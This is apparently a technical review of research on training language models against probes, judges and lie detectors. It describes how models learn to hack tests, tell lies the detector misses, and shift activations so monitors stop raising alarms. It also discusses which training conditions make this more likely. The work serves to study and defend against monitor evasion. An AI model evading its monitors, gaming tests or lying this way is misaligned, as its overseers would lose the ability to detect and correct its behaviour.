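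If the probe's errors were random, doubling the penalty would, by contrast, make an honest attempt beat a hack whenever the model had more than a 17% chance of solving the problem. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, but they also gave the model more to gain from lowering its probe score.

The researchers measured this pressure by dividing the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the other rewards the model earned. Runs with a higher ratio hacked less often (a correlation of −0.65) and had more negative drift (−0.24). The second correlation is weak and accounts for only about 6% of the variation in drift, so penalty size alone doesn't predict how much a model will evade a probe.

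The most severe setup combined a double penalty with one that grew in proportion to the probe's score. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and gave useless answers that avoided the penalty. Wong and colleagues count this as hacking the detector. Across all the degenerate runs with probes, average drift was −0.62, the largest they report. The model no longer overwrote the tests, so a developer who counted only those hacks would have counted these runs as successes.

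Developers can also drop flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. A dropped answer doesn't contribute to the reward signal, so the model has less direct pressure to avoid whatever triggered the detector. The researchers found no representation drift with this method in the programming runs. But hacks that the probe had missed from the start kept their full reward, so the model still learned to hack in some runs. Dropping answers gave no benefit with the text-reading judge.

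Dropping flagged answers can fail even if the detector never misses. When the researchers dropped every answer that the true labels marked as a hack, the model still learned to hack in four of ten runs. The label covered only answers that successfully overwrote the tests and didn't also solve the problem. Failed attempts to overwrite the tests therefore stayed in training, as did correct solutions that overwrote them unnecessarily. Training reinforced these answers, and overwriting spread. Unlike a penalty, dropping hacks doesn't directly discourage them.

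The narrow label also matters for the comparison of random and systematic misses, because the two kinds of detectors may have penalized somewhat different behaviors in addition to making different errors. The simulated detectors used this definition of a hack, whereas a probe for deception might respond to any attempt to overwrite the tests. Penalizing some of those attempts could discourage a behavior that leads to hacking, even though the label counts them as false alarms.

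### Gaps that several judges share

The judge's errors were systematic. Another language model searched the training answers for features that might predict these errors, and the researchers tested 70 candidates on the hacks. Of these, 37 had a statistically significant correlation with whether the judge was right, compared with about 3.5 expected by chance. Most concerned how the model presented its code. Some features linked to misses became much more common under the judge's penalty than in unmonitored runs, and one rose from 5% of hacks to 29%.

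The strongest correlation between any single feature and the judge's accuracy on hacks was 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Correcting the judge's response to one feature might therefore bring little improvement, even though many small weaknesses together were enough for the model to learn from during training. The significance tests are approximate because they treat answers from the same run as independent.

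Wong and colleagues then had three other judges assess answers from three runs in which Qwen3 235B had supplied the penalty. Qwen3 235B's accuracy had fallen by 43% during training. The other judges had never affected the reward, yet their accuracy fell by 34% (DeepSeek V4 Flash), 33% (Kimi K2.5) and 30% (GLM 5.1). The confidence intervals are wide, at about ±15 to 20 points, but all exclude zero.

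These judges evidently shared many of the same gaps. If their misses had been unrelated, learning to get past one judge would not have systematically affected the others. A developer who keeps a second judge to check the first therefore can't assume that the second will remain accurate. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better instructions might reduce this effect.

### Results on medical advice and biographies

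Wong and colleagues used what they had learned from the programming task to change the detectors in the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds to raise recall, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and either used a more capable judge or dropped the answers that the probe flagged. On medical questions, the original probe hadn't reduced hacking. The revised probe cut it by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, and the improved judge cut it by 23.2 points.

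The medical probe's success came with many false alarms. On labelled examples, it flagged 75% of hacks but also 48% of harmless answers. That false-alarm rate may be acceptable in training, where a false alarm only removes an answer from the batch, but it would make the probe useless for blocking replies to real patients.

Results on the biographies were more divided. The improved judge eliminated hacking, a reduction of 86.2 points, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. This probe had been trained on other data to detect invented facts. It caught 68% of hacks on labelled examples, but only about 30% as hacking spread during training.

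At the same threshold, the probe had flagged about 32% of harmless answers in the labelled set. If that rate stayed the same during training, the probe ended up flagging hacks no more often than honest biographies, so its verdicts did not favor honest answers. Two changes that had seemed to help in programming, dropping flagged answers and using easier problems, made the biography probe slightly worse. A method that prevents representation drift can't help much if the probe already misses the hacks that training favors.

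These two tasks show that the failures aren't limited to programming, but all the results come from the same small model. Wong and colleagues note that larger models might behave in more sophisticated ways during training.

### Errors that researchers design themselves

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the pattern of errors by building errors into a checker for sums of decimal numbers, which have exact answers. The checker made some errors at random and others by a fixed rule, such as accepting any answer that contained a certain word. Accepting a wrong answer has the same effect on training as missing a hack, since both reward something that should earn nothing.

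The table gives the percentage of new problems that two models solved after training. Before training, they solved 20.6% and 16.2% with the same sampling settings as in training.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random 20% | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| A random 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| All within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
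| All containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| All containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did much less damage than any of the fixed rules. The models learned to satisfy each rule, and the harm depended on what else changed in their answers. They could easily start a correct solution with "Certainly", but rewarding "python" led them to write imitation programs with made-up results and nearly stop solving the problems. The same patterns appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model.

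A smaller gap could even do more harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the rule that accepted approximate answers, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the correct value. The checker then made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because training pushed their answers consistently in one direction. Because the researchers controlled both the pattern and the rate of errors, this is stronger evidence that the pattern matters than the comparison of real and simulated detectors. The checker processed only final text, so the experiment applies only to semantic evasion.

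It also shows that training can leave a systematic gap unused. A version of Qwen that already followed instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that accepted wrong answers containing the word had no effect on it. When the checker accepted such answers only half the time, the models didn't exploit the rule, and training went almost normally. A detector may therefore not need to catch every case in a blind spot to keep models from exploiting it, particularly if the exploit interferes with the task.

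Random errors aren't harmless either. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model about the size of Qwen3-4B to explain decisions made by access-control rules. They could compute which facts had determined each decision, so they could score every explanation exactly. Training with this exact score raised the model's score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

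The researchers then trained the model with flawed scores. One was too generous because it didn't penalize irrelevant reasons, and it rewarded the model for listing many of them. The model's true score fell to 0.667 and 0.639 in two runs, but the flawed score stayed close to its maximum and hid the decline. Another score was wrong about each fact at random 15% of the time, and the true scores were almost as low, at 0.678 and 0.648. These random errors wasted the training signal, but the model didn't learn to pad its explanations, and the flawed score was lower than the true one. In the researchers' main set of experiments, overgenerous scoring also did about 2.3 times as much damage as overly harsh scoring for the same amount of error in ranking answers. That ratio remained very uncertain when they repeated the work with other software and another model.

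Real errors often lie between these extremes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured the mistakes of automatic answer checkers on nearly 25,000 groups, each containing eight answers to the same mathematics problem. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. In a simple statistical model, this means eight answers carry only as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The random flips used by Wong and colleagues don't cluster this way. If a group contains four hacks and each has a 10% chance of escaping detection, all four escape in one group in 10,000 when the misses are independent, but in one group in ten when the hacks always escape or get caught together.

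Xin doesn't separate the effect of shared answer formats from that of problem difficulty. The distinction matters for exploitation because a model can learn to use a format that a checker misjudges, but it can't choose which problems it receives in training. It can exploit a gap tied to certain problems only if it learns to recognize those problems and cheat on them.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found gaps of this kind that training didn't exploit. It used a public set of programming problems whose tests always accept certain wrong programs. One group of models trained on these tests and another on a more thorough set, with five seeds and 400 steps for each. The weaker tests rewarded some wrong programs, but the share of rewards going to them didn't grow during training. On new problems, the models trained on the weaker tests solved only 0.2 percentage points fewer than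 the others, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.75 points.

Nearly the same errors had appeared in the models' answers before training, so the tests rewarded mistakes the models already made. In the largest category of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, which may explain why the share didn't grow. A wrong program that happens to pass one problem's tests is of little use on the next, whereas overwriting a test function works on every problem. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or a longer training run might find a feature these gaps in the tests have in common.

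## Experiments on when training finds the gaps

In 2025, Baker and colleagues penalized a reasoning model when its visible thoughts revealed a plan to cheat, and the thoughts changed and no longer triggered the monitor. Researchers have since varied the conditions of such training while keeping the detector frozen, which helps explain why a model exploits a detector's gaps in some runs and not in others.

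### A lie detector that decides which answers get checked

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, considered a developer with two groups of human labellers. The cheap labellers don't notice lies and prefer them to the truth, while the expensive ones recognize lies and prefer the truth. To save money, the developer has the expensive labellers check a small sample of answers, trains a lie detector on the results, and then sends the expensive labellers only the answers that the detector flags. The cheap labellers see the rest and reward the lies that the detector missed.

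The researchers built a data set of 65,000 examples for this experiment. Each example contains background facts for an AI assistant, a question about one of those facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, the facts include an internal log showing that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

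The detector was a linear probe on the last token at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and replaced the human labellers with fixed rewards for the rest:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---:|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector flags | −1 |

If the two answers in an example have rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, the simulated labeller prefers the first with probability

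*e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂)

An undetected lie is therefore chosen over the truth 73% of the time. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict these choices, then used its scores to train the assistant with GRPO.

The detector affected only the labels, and it always read the original model's activations on existing answers. Training the assistant couldn't change those activations, so the experiment measures semantic evasion, and its results don't apply to representation evasion.

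### How much the detector has to catch

If the detector's misses were random and its recall were *t*, a lie would earn 2(1 − *t*) − *t*, or 2 − 3*t*, on average. A truthful answer earns one point, so a lie would earn less whenever recall exceeded one third. But in the GRPO runs, lying rose to over 85% of answers once recall fell below about 70% to 75%.

So over a wide range of recall, the average lie in the data earned less than the truth, but the trained model still lied almost every time. In a run with a recall of 57%, an average lie would have earned 0.29 points. The trained model lied in 93% of its answers to 100 test prompts, and almost all of those lies scored below the detector's threshold, so the model had learned to tell the kind of lie that the detector misses. This is clearer evidence of exploitation than the failure of the probe and judge in the experiments by Wong and colleagues,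 where hacking would have increased the model's reward even if the misses had been random.

Higher recall lowers the reward for lying and also leaves fewer examples from which to learn which lies the detector misses. Among 60,000 lies, a detector with 70% recall misses 18,000 and one with 91% recall misses 5,400. The reward model has to learn from these examples what an undetected lie looks like before its rewards can teach the assistant the same thing.

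Cundy and Gleave tested this by training another reward model on the exact rewards instead of the simulated labellers' noisy choices. It learned more from the same data, and the detector needed a higher recall to keep the assistant honest. At a recall of 88%, this reward model recognized about 35% of the undetected lies, and the assistant lied in roughly a quarter of its answers. At a recall of 70%, it recognized about 55% of them, and the assistant lied in about 90% of its answers. The researchers doubt that this modest improvement in the reward model can fully explain the large rise in lying.

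They recommend a recall above 90%, but that figure depends on how well the reward model learns. They expect larger models to need fewer examples, so a gap could become exploitable at a recall that was high enough in these experiments. Tests on models with one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear trend with size, although all three ended up mostly honest when recall was above 90%. The detector's training data also came from the same collection as the answers it judged. A developer whose detector was trained on other material would first have to measure its recall on the answers it will judge.

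Lowering the threshold raises recall but causes more false positives. In this experiment, recall above 99% required a false positive rate above 10%. False positives did not harm training in the main scheme, because an expensive labeller would review the flagged answer and find it truthful. Cundy and Gleave also tried giving every flagged answer −1 without review, which avoids the need for most of the expensive labels but punishes some truthful answers. Models were mostly honest at a recall of 80% to 90%, but lying increased again above 90%. This result is preliminary, and in one run at 95% recall the model lied much more than in the others.

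### Learning from its own attempts

GRPO is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just written. Cundy and Gleave compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), an off-policy method that trains the model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. With DPO, lying stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall. Lying increased gradually as recall fell, without the sudden jump seen with GRPO.

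The difference probably comes from which answers each method compares. In these GRPO runs, the model wrote eight answers to each question. Suppose six are lies that differ only in wording, and two of those resemble lies that the detector missed. The reward model scores those two higher, so training reinforces their wording. DPO compares only one lie with one true answer to the question, and the two differ in many ways. The model can learn that lies are often preferred, but the comparison gives little information about which wording made a particular lie preferred.

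The DPO results fit this explanation. A model that copied how often the labellers prefer lies would lie in 73% of its answers if the detector caught nothing, and its lying would decrease steadily as the detector's recall rose. The DPO models followed this pattern closely. They had learned how often the labellers preferred lies but could not tailor their answers to the detector.

Both methods used the same labelled pairs, so extra data can't explain the difference in their results. But exploration wasn't the only thing that set them apart, since GRPO also used a separate reward model and a different training objective. The DPO models weren't especially honest, given that the original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers to these prompts. Developers who choose off-policy training for safety also usually get a less capable model.

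A study of toxic language suggests the same is true of activations. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a probe to supply the preferences for DPO. To their surprise, the probe kept more of its accuracy after this training than after classifier-based methods. They describe the work as an initial exploration, and it covers only toxicity.

### When a KL penalty helps

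Cundy and Gleave varied the strength of the KL penalty, β, at two levels of recall. At roughly 68% recall, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and lying fell toward zero as β increased. At roughly 91% recall, β mattered much less. The researchers think this is because the reward model's training data contained too few undetected lies for it to reward them reliably, which left little for the KL penalty to prevent.

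The sensitivity at lower recall fits the theory section's formula for the optimal policy, where a modest change in β can greatly change how often the model uses a blind spot.

At β = 0.001, every answer followed one template, which began by announcing caution and then cited what "initial reports" suggested. This matches the earlier prediction that training with a weak KL penalty settles on a single evasive template. At the default of 0.1, answers were varied and fluent, but the model still lied in most of them when recall was low, so a developer can't count on an evasive model sounding strange.

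The KL penalty could keep the model truthful only because the model it started from rarely lied. If the starting model had often told undetected lies, the penalty would have preserved that behavior. Cundy and Gleave also question whether developers of the largest models would use a strong enough penalty, since recent training methods for reasoning models use smaller and smaller values of β.

### Sending gradients through the detector

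A developer can use a detector's score in training in two ways. The first is to subtract the score from the reward, treating it as a number like any other. The second is to add the score to the training loss and let the training algorithm work out how each of the model's weights affects it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give a formula that separates the two. For an answer *y* with score *s*, and with the model's probabilities written π, the average score changes with the weights as

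E[*s* · ∇ ln π(*y*)] + E[∇*s*]

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the score. As in the Price equation, the first term covers changes in how likely each answer is, and the second covers changes in an answer's score when its text stays the same. A reward penalty uses only the first term, while a loss penalty with gradients uses the second and can also include the first.

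For a linear probe, the second term comes from the score *w* · *h* + *b*, which falls fastest when the activations *h* move directly against *w*. With the earlier weights of (1, 0.5, −2), that direction is (−1, −0.5, 2). A loss penalty gives the training algorithm this exact direction, which has thousands of components in a real model. A reward penalty gives it only a number, so the model has to sample different answers before the training algorithm can identify what lowers that number.

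Updates can change the activations even without the second term. This is how the reward penalties that Wong and colleagues used could shift the activations away from what a probe detects.

Fel and colleagues measured how much the second term adds. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on arithmetic puzzles and told it not to open a file containing the target number. With ordinary training, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalties based on an internal score nearly eliminated this cheating, whether or not gradients passed through the score. The models trained with these penalties solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

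The methods worked equally well judged by the model's behavior, but they affected the original probe very differently. The researchers tested the probe on stored attempts by the untrained model. Averaged over three runs, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates with gradients, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 with the other methods. Training with gradients had created a large blind spot in a model that no longer cheated, and no one could have detected it from the model's current behavior.

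A second experiment, on harmful requests, included a comparison without any penalty. Fel and colleagues trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and measured how well the original probe separated harmful answers from safe ones:

| Use of the probe in training | AUROC of the original probe after 50 updates |
|---|---:|
| No penalty for harm | 0.87 |
| Score used as a reward | 0.84–0.86 |
| Gradients through the score | 0.58–0.64 |

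To isolate the gradient's effect, the researchers then took a training method that didn't send gradients through the model's own activations and added a penalty that did. With the added penalty, the AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.82 for Mistral, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 for Llama. These experiments on harmful requests used one run per setting, but the results agree across both models and with the three-run experiment on puzzles.

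Gradient penalties also affected more layers than reward penalties did. When Wong and colleagues used reward penalties, probe scores fell mainly near the layer used for the penalty. In the harmful-request experiment, the gradient penalty used layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward. After 400 updates on Mistral, the layer-19 probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. A spare probe on another layer may therefore reveal a problem after reward penalties but fail along with the main probe after gradient penalties.

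A detector can lose some accuracy during training even when the model isn't penalized for being detected. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while a model trained with GRPO on a coding reward. A developer who sees a similar decline should compare it with a run that doesn't use the detector before attributing it to evasion.

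### When the alarms stop

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) compared reward and loss penalties over longer training. Its detector uses an approach called representational effective theory. A small network reads the activations of all tokens so far and compresses them into a short list of numbers that should be enough to predict the next such list. Labelled examples then tie the first number to reward hacking.

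Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the detector before the model had learned to hack. A different language model wrote solutions to programming problems, including some with exploits and some in which it considered but rejected an exploit. The researchers ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that rarely hacked, and trained the detector on the resulting activations. Reinforcement learning later produced a version of the model that hacked often. On that version's answers, the unchanged detector separated hacking tokens from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.995.

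They then repeated the reinforcement learning with the detector in use and trained for 720 steps, twice the original length. With the reward penalty, each flagged token lost four points, and an answer with at least 20 high-scoring tokens also lost its four-point bonus for passing the tests. With the loss penalty, the rewards did not change, but gradients passed through the detector whenever a token's score exceeded a threshold.

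Reward penalties kept hacking near zero in all three runs, with either the new detector or an ordinary linear probe. With loss penalties, hacking eventually took over in ten of twelve runs, three for each of four detectors. Loss penalties from the new type of detector kept hacking low for roughly the first 300 steps.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked the detectors by feeding the same 553 stored answers, 278 of them hacks, to the trained models. After training with reward penalties, the detectors still flagged nearly all of the hacks, with few false alarms. After training with loss penalties, the detector used in each of the twelve runs flagged none of the answers, including in the two runs where the model still rarely hacked.

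However, the main version of the new detector could still distinguish hacking from other text. After the loss penalties, its AUROC on individual tokens was 0.992 to 0.993, almost as high as before. AUROC can stay high because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose hacking tokens originally score 0.9, other tokens score 0.1 and the threshold is 0.7. If training lowers the scores to 0.3 and 0.01, the order stays the same but the hacking tokens no longer trigger the alarm. Many of the lies in Cundy and Gleave's run with 57% recall also scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers. In both cases, scores just below the threshold were enough to avoid the penalty, so training put little pressure on them to fall further.

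A silent detector of this kind misses hacks at its current threshold, but the activations still contain the information needed to detect them. That information helps only if the developer checks the detector on known hacks during training. A developer who tracked only the number of alarms would see it fall to zero and might conclude that training had succeeded.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradients. The reward penalty removed the bonus for a detected hack, while the loss penalty left it in place, so a model that silenced the detector could get the full reward for hacking. The better results with reward penalties may partly reflect this difference. The check on stored answers also can't reveal a new type of hack that the detector never recognized.

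These results look more favorable to reward penalties than those of Wong and colleagues, and false alarms may be one reason. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's reward penalty has no effect on a group of answers if the detector flags nothing in it, so with an accurate detector the penalty has almost no further effect on the activations once hacking is rare. In Wong and colleagues' run with a low threshold, false alarms were frequent, so training rewarded lower detector scores even though the model never hacked. The two studies also used different models, tasks and detectors, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

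### Longer training

Short runs can make a loss penalty look safer than it is. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) examined emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. Penalizing a fixed set of sparse-autoencoder features suppressed the misbehavior during one pass through the training data, but it gradually returned with further passes, even under strong penalties. The evidence best fits the misbehavior returning through other representations at or before the penalized layer.

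Fel and colleagues use a small linear model to explain why this can happen and how fast. They completely remove the direction that encodes an unwanted feature *x*, which is the limiting case of a very strong penalty, and then continue training. If *w* holds the weights with which the model reads its activations and *P* removes the old direction, the encoding *W* of the feature grows at the rate

−(*Pw*) · E[δ*x*]

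where δ is the model's error on each example. Immediately after the removal, E[δ*x*] equals −β*ₓ*, where β*ₓ* is the feature's weight in the best possible predictor. The new encoding therefore starts to grow at a rate proportional to how useful the feature is for the task. A feature with no use doesn't return, and one that is twice as useful returns twice as fast at first.

In the simulation, the correlation between the feature and one of the remaining activations rose from 0.02 to 0.61. A large language model is far more complicated, but the formula fits the pattern in the longer experiments. When the unwanted behavior keeps its full reward, there is continuing pressure during training to rebuild whatever the penalty suppressed. A developer can reduce this pressure by removing the reward as well as penalizing the detector's score.

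### When a low score says little

Most developers can't label every answer, so they would like to use the detector's score as evidence that training worked. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) tested how reliable that evidence is. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems with one visible test and additional hidden tests. Passing the visible test earned the reward, so the model could hack by writing a program that just returned that test's expected output.

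One of their detectors was a linear probe. The other two measured how early the model had settled on its answer. They cut its reasoning off partway, at five points in one version and one point in the other, asked for an immediate answer, and counted how often it matched the final one. The researchers expected hacks to produce early matches because copying an answer from the visible test needs no reasoning. These two detectors don't read activations, but training can exploit their gaps in the same way.

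All three detectors had passed a test on stored answers, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.78. Zhou and Tao trained the model three times with each detector, changing only the random seed between runs.

| Detector used in training | Typical final score | Answers that hacked, by run |
|---|---:|---|
| Early answers, five cut-off points | 0 | 15.6%, 93.8%, 88.3% |
| Early answers, one cut-off point | 0 | 93.0%, 13.3%, 9.4% |
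| Linear probe | about 0.000000001 | 95.3%, 96.9%, 96.1% |
| None | – | 98.4% |

With the early-answer detectors, the median score was zero in all six runs, but the hacking rate ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. In the runs with little hacking, the model often solved the problem. In the others, it had learned to begin with generic remarks about planning, which pushed the hack past the cut-off points. With one cut-off point, the average score was lowest in the run that hacked most.

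Low scores were easy to reach because the penalty compared each answer with seven others to the same problem and applied only to those that settled earlier than average. If all eight settled equally late, none lost points. This explains why the scores fell, but the low scores were uninformative because honest work and delayed hacks produced the same reading. Zhou and Tao could tell them apart only by running the programs on the hidden tests.

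The linear probe failed for a different reason. The researchers had validated it on the last token of the program, but during training the software appended a question asking whether the model had been truthful, followed by the answer "Yes", and read the probe on the last token of that addition. The score there was practically zero from the first recorded step. The probe outputs a probability, and the slope of such a function near zero is as small as its value. The probe therefore supplied neither a noticeable penalty nor a useful gradient, and the model trained almost as if there were no detector.

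This was a setup error. If the models had learned to evade the probe, their hacks would have scored normally at first and then lower over many updates, as in the experiments by Fel and colleagues. When Zhou and Tao read the probe at the correct position after training, its scores on the three models' answers averaged 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the model trained without a detector. In the original validation, hacks had averaged 0.80 and honest answers 0.46. The probe could probably still have given some signal at that position, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would have stopped the hacking.

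Developers can catch such an error before the first update by running known hacks through the training software and comparing their scores with those from validation. Repeating this check later can reveal representation evasion. It won't reveal semantic evasion, because the known hacks may not resemble the ones the model has learned to produce. Developers therefore also need an independent check on new answers.

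### Which conditions matter

The ratings below take into account how many models and runs each result covers and how well the experiment isolated the condition.

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher recall | Less exploitation, with a sharp change at about 70–75% in one setting | Moderate. Cundy and Gleave tested three model sizes on one data set, and the turning point is unlikely to be general. |
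| More false alarms, penalized without review | Possibly more lying, even at high recall | Weak. The result is preliminary and one run strongly affects it. |
| Model trains on its own answers | More exploitation | Moderate. The difference was large, but GRPO and DPO differ in other ways. |
| Stronger KL penalty | Less semantic evasion at 68% recall, little effect at 91% | Moderate for a truthful starting model. The experiment doesn't cover representation evasion. |
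| Gradients through the detector | Original detector loses much more accuracy or stops raising alarms | Strong for the models tested. Fel and colleagues isolated the effect, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw the alarms stop in twelve runs. |
| Detector's score used only as reward | Usually a smaller loss of accuracy, but activations can still shift | Mixed. The results of Wong and colleagues are less favorable than those of the other two studies. |
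| Longer training with a fixed loss penalty | Unwanted behavior returns after early success | Moderate. Ustaomeroglu and Qu and *BLOCK-EM* found this with different behaviors. |
| Near-zero detector score after training | No reliable relation to the amount of hacking | Strong as a counterexample. Zhou and Tao ran too few seeds to estimate how often it happens. |
| Probe read at a token position where nobody validated it | Can leave training with almost no penalty | Clear in the one case observed, in all three runs. |

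## Detectors that are retrained during or after training

When a detector stops raising alarms, its developer can run labelled examples through the trained model and fit a new probe to the resulting activations. If the new probe works, the old one was out of date and the model still carries the information. If no new probe works, training has made the information harder to read.

### The refitting test

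Suppose a probe reads only two activations, uses the first as its score and raises an alarm above 2. Before training, deceptive answers average (3, 1) and honest ones (1, 1), so the probe separates them. Training could then change the averages in several ways:

| Change in the activations | Deceptive | Honest | Effect on the old probe | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups shift | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | No alarms, but the order is still right | Lower the threshold to 0 |
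| The difference moves to the second activation | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | Same score for both | Fit a new probe |
| The difference disappears | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Same score for both | None with these activations |

A failed refit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may remain at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found both staleness and real loss of information in small language models. Information was lost when a training objective pulled the model's activations toward a reconstruction made from a short text description of them. Training erased the details that the reconstruction left out, and newly fitted probes could no longer recover them, although the model predicted text as well as before.

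Staleness appeared during continued training. Within 1,500 steps, probes that had matched the model fell almost to chance, but the information was intact. Dingeto repaired the probes without any labels by running the same texts through the earlier and later versions of the model. If *h*₀ stands for the earlier activations and *h* for the later ones, the repair finds a matrix *A* and a list of constants *c* such that

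*h*₀ ≈ *A* *h* + *c*

The old probe can then score the new activations as *w* · (*A* *h* + *c*) + *b*. This restored its performance in all nine cases. When *A* could only rotate the activations, it recovered about half of the lost performance, so training had also stretched or skewed the activations.

This method takes little compute, but the repaired probe will still miss any kind of lie that the probe missed before training.

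### Refitting after every update

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tested refitting while training was still going on. At each step, the model wrote answers, probes scored every token, and gradients passed through the probes to lower the scores. Nothing else in the training pushed the model toward safer or more honest answers. The loss had two parts:

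average over tokens of Σ max(0, 1 + *z*) + β · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Here *z* is a probe's score, which is positive when the probe flags the token, and Σ sums over the probes if there are several. The first part is a hinge loss. A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, and one that scores −0.4 still adds 0.6 although it raises no alarm. A token that scores −1 or below adds nothing, so training pushes scores past the threshold of 0 and stops at −1. The KL term is computed only on ordinary, harmless exchanges, so it preserves the model's general abilities without directly constraining its answers to harmful requests.

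For harmfulness, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. For honesty, they trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. They used either a single linear probe or a group of probes that flags a token if any member does. The group they studied most had 16 nonlinear probes.

The researchers kept the probes frozen in one set of runs and refitted them after every model update in another. There were 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. Each refit used the current model's activations on the original labelled texts, which for harmfulness were 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers.

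With frozen probes, the hinge loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Every model's harmful answers stayed above 0.40 on a usefulness scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted in the same direction until the harmful ones were below the threshold, as in the first row of the table above.

Such a shift is an easy way to reduce the loss, which rewards low scores on every answer and never requires a high one. Subtracting 2 from every score reduces a penalty of 1.5 to zero. Refitting the probe removes this gain, because the shift also moves the activations of the labelled examples and the refit therefore raises the probe's constant by about 2. To lower the penalty permanently, the model has to write answers whose activations resemble those of the harmless examples more than those of the harmful ones.

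Updating the probes substantially reduced harmful compliance in what the models wrote, and the models kept at least 95% of their original score on general tests. Fitting a new probe from scratch after each update worked about as well as continuing to train the previous one.

But the models openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and their new answers were often strange. The Llama model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish", and a large share of answers, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. The probes penalized harmful content without specifying a good response, and the models learned several ways to avoid producing harmful content.

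The honesty results were cleaner. On 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with the single linear probe, 0.70 with the nonlinear group, and 0.75 with a group of linear probes. The model's answers stayed coherent and often challenged a false premise. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose which stage of training to report. With only 100 questions, each score also has a margin of error of about 0.10.

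### Whether the property stays readable

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes and tested them on held-out examples. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer (0.5 is chance).

| Model and property | Before training | After training against one linear probe | After training against 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
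| Qwen3-14B, honesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

All the values are within 0.03 of the original model's. After training against frozen probes, the values for harmfulness were almost the same, at 0.85 to 0.90. Refitting the probes during training therefore changed the model's behavior a lot but barely affected readability. The frozen probes were out of date, and a developer could have replaced them after training.

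A 0.03 drop in AUROC can mean a larger drop in recall at a strict threshold. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, recall at a 1% false positive rate is about 83% for an AUROC of 0.99, 25% for 0.88 and 19% for 0.85. The harmfulness probes would therefore have made poor alarms at that threshold even before training.

On MASK, a fresh probe scored only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training preserved most of the signal the probe could detect, but that signal was weak from the start. The probes therefore could not reliably confirm the honesty gains on MASK.

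It's also uncertain whether data that experimenters supply can reveal new blind spots. Each refit used the same labelled texts, and when the researchers tested readability on the training prompts, they used answers written by the original model. Checks on stored texts can reveal representation evasion but may miss semantic evasion.

A set of 750 harmful examples may contain none of a rare kind. If training then makes this kind common, the set will still contain no examples of it, however often the developer refits the probe on that set.

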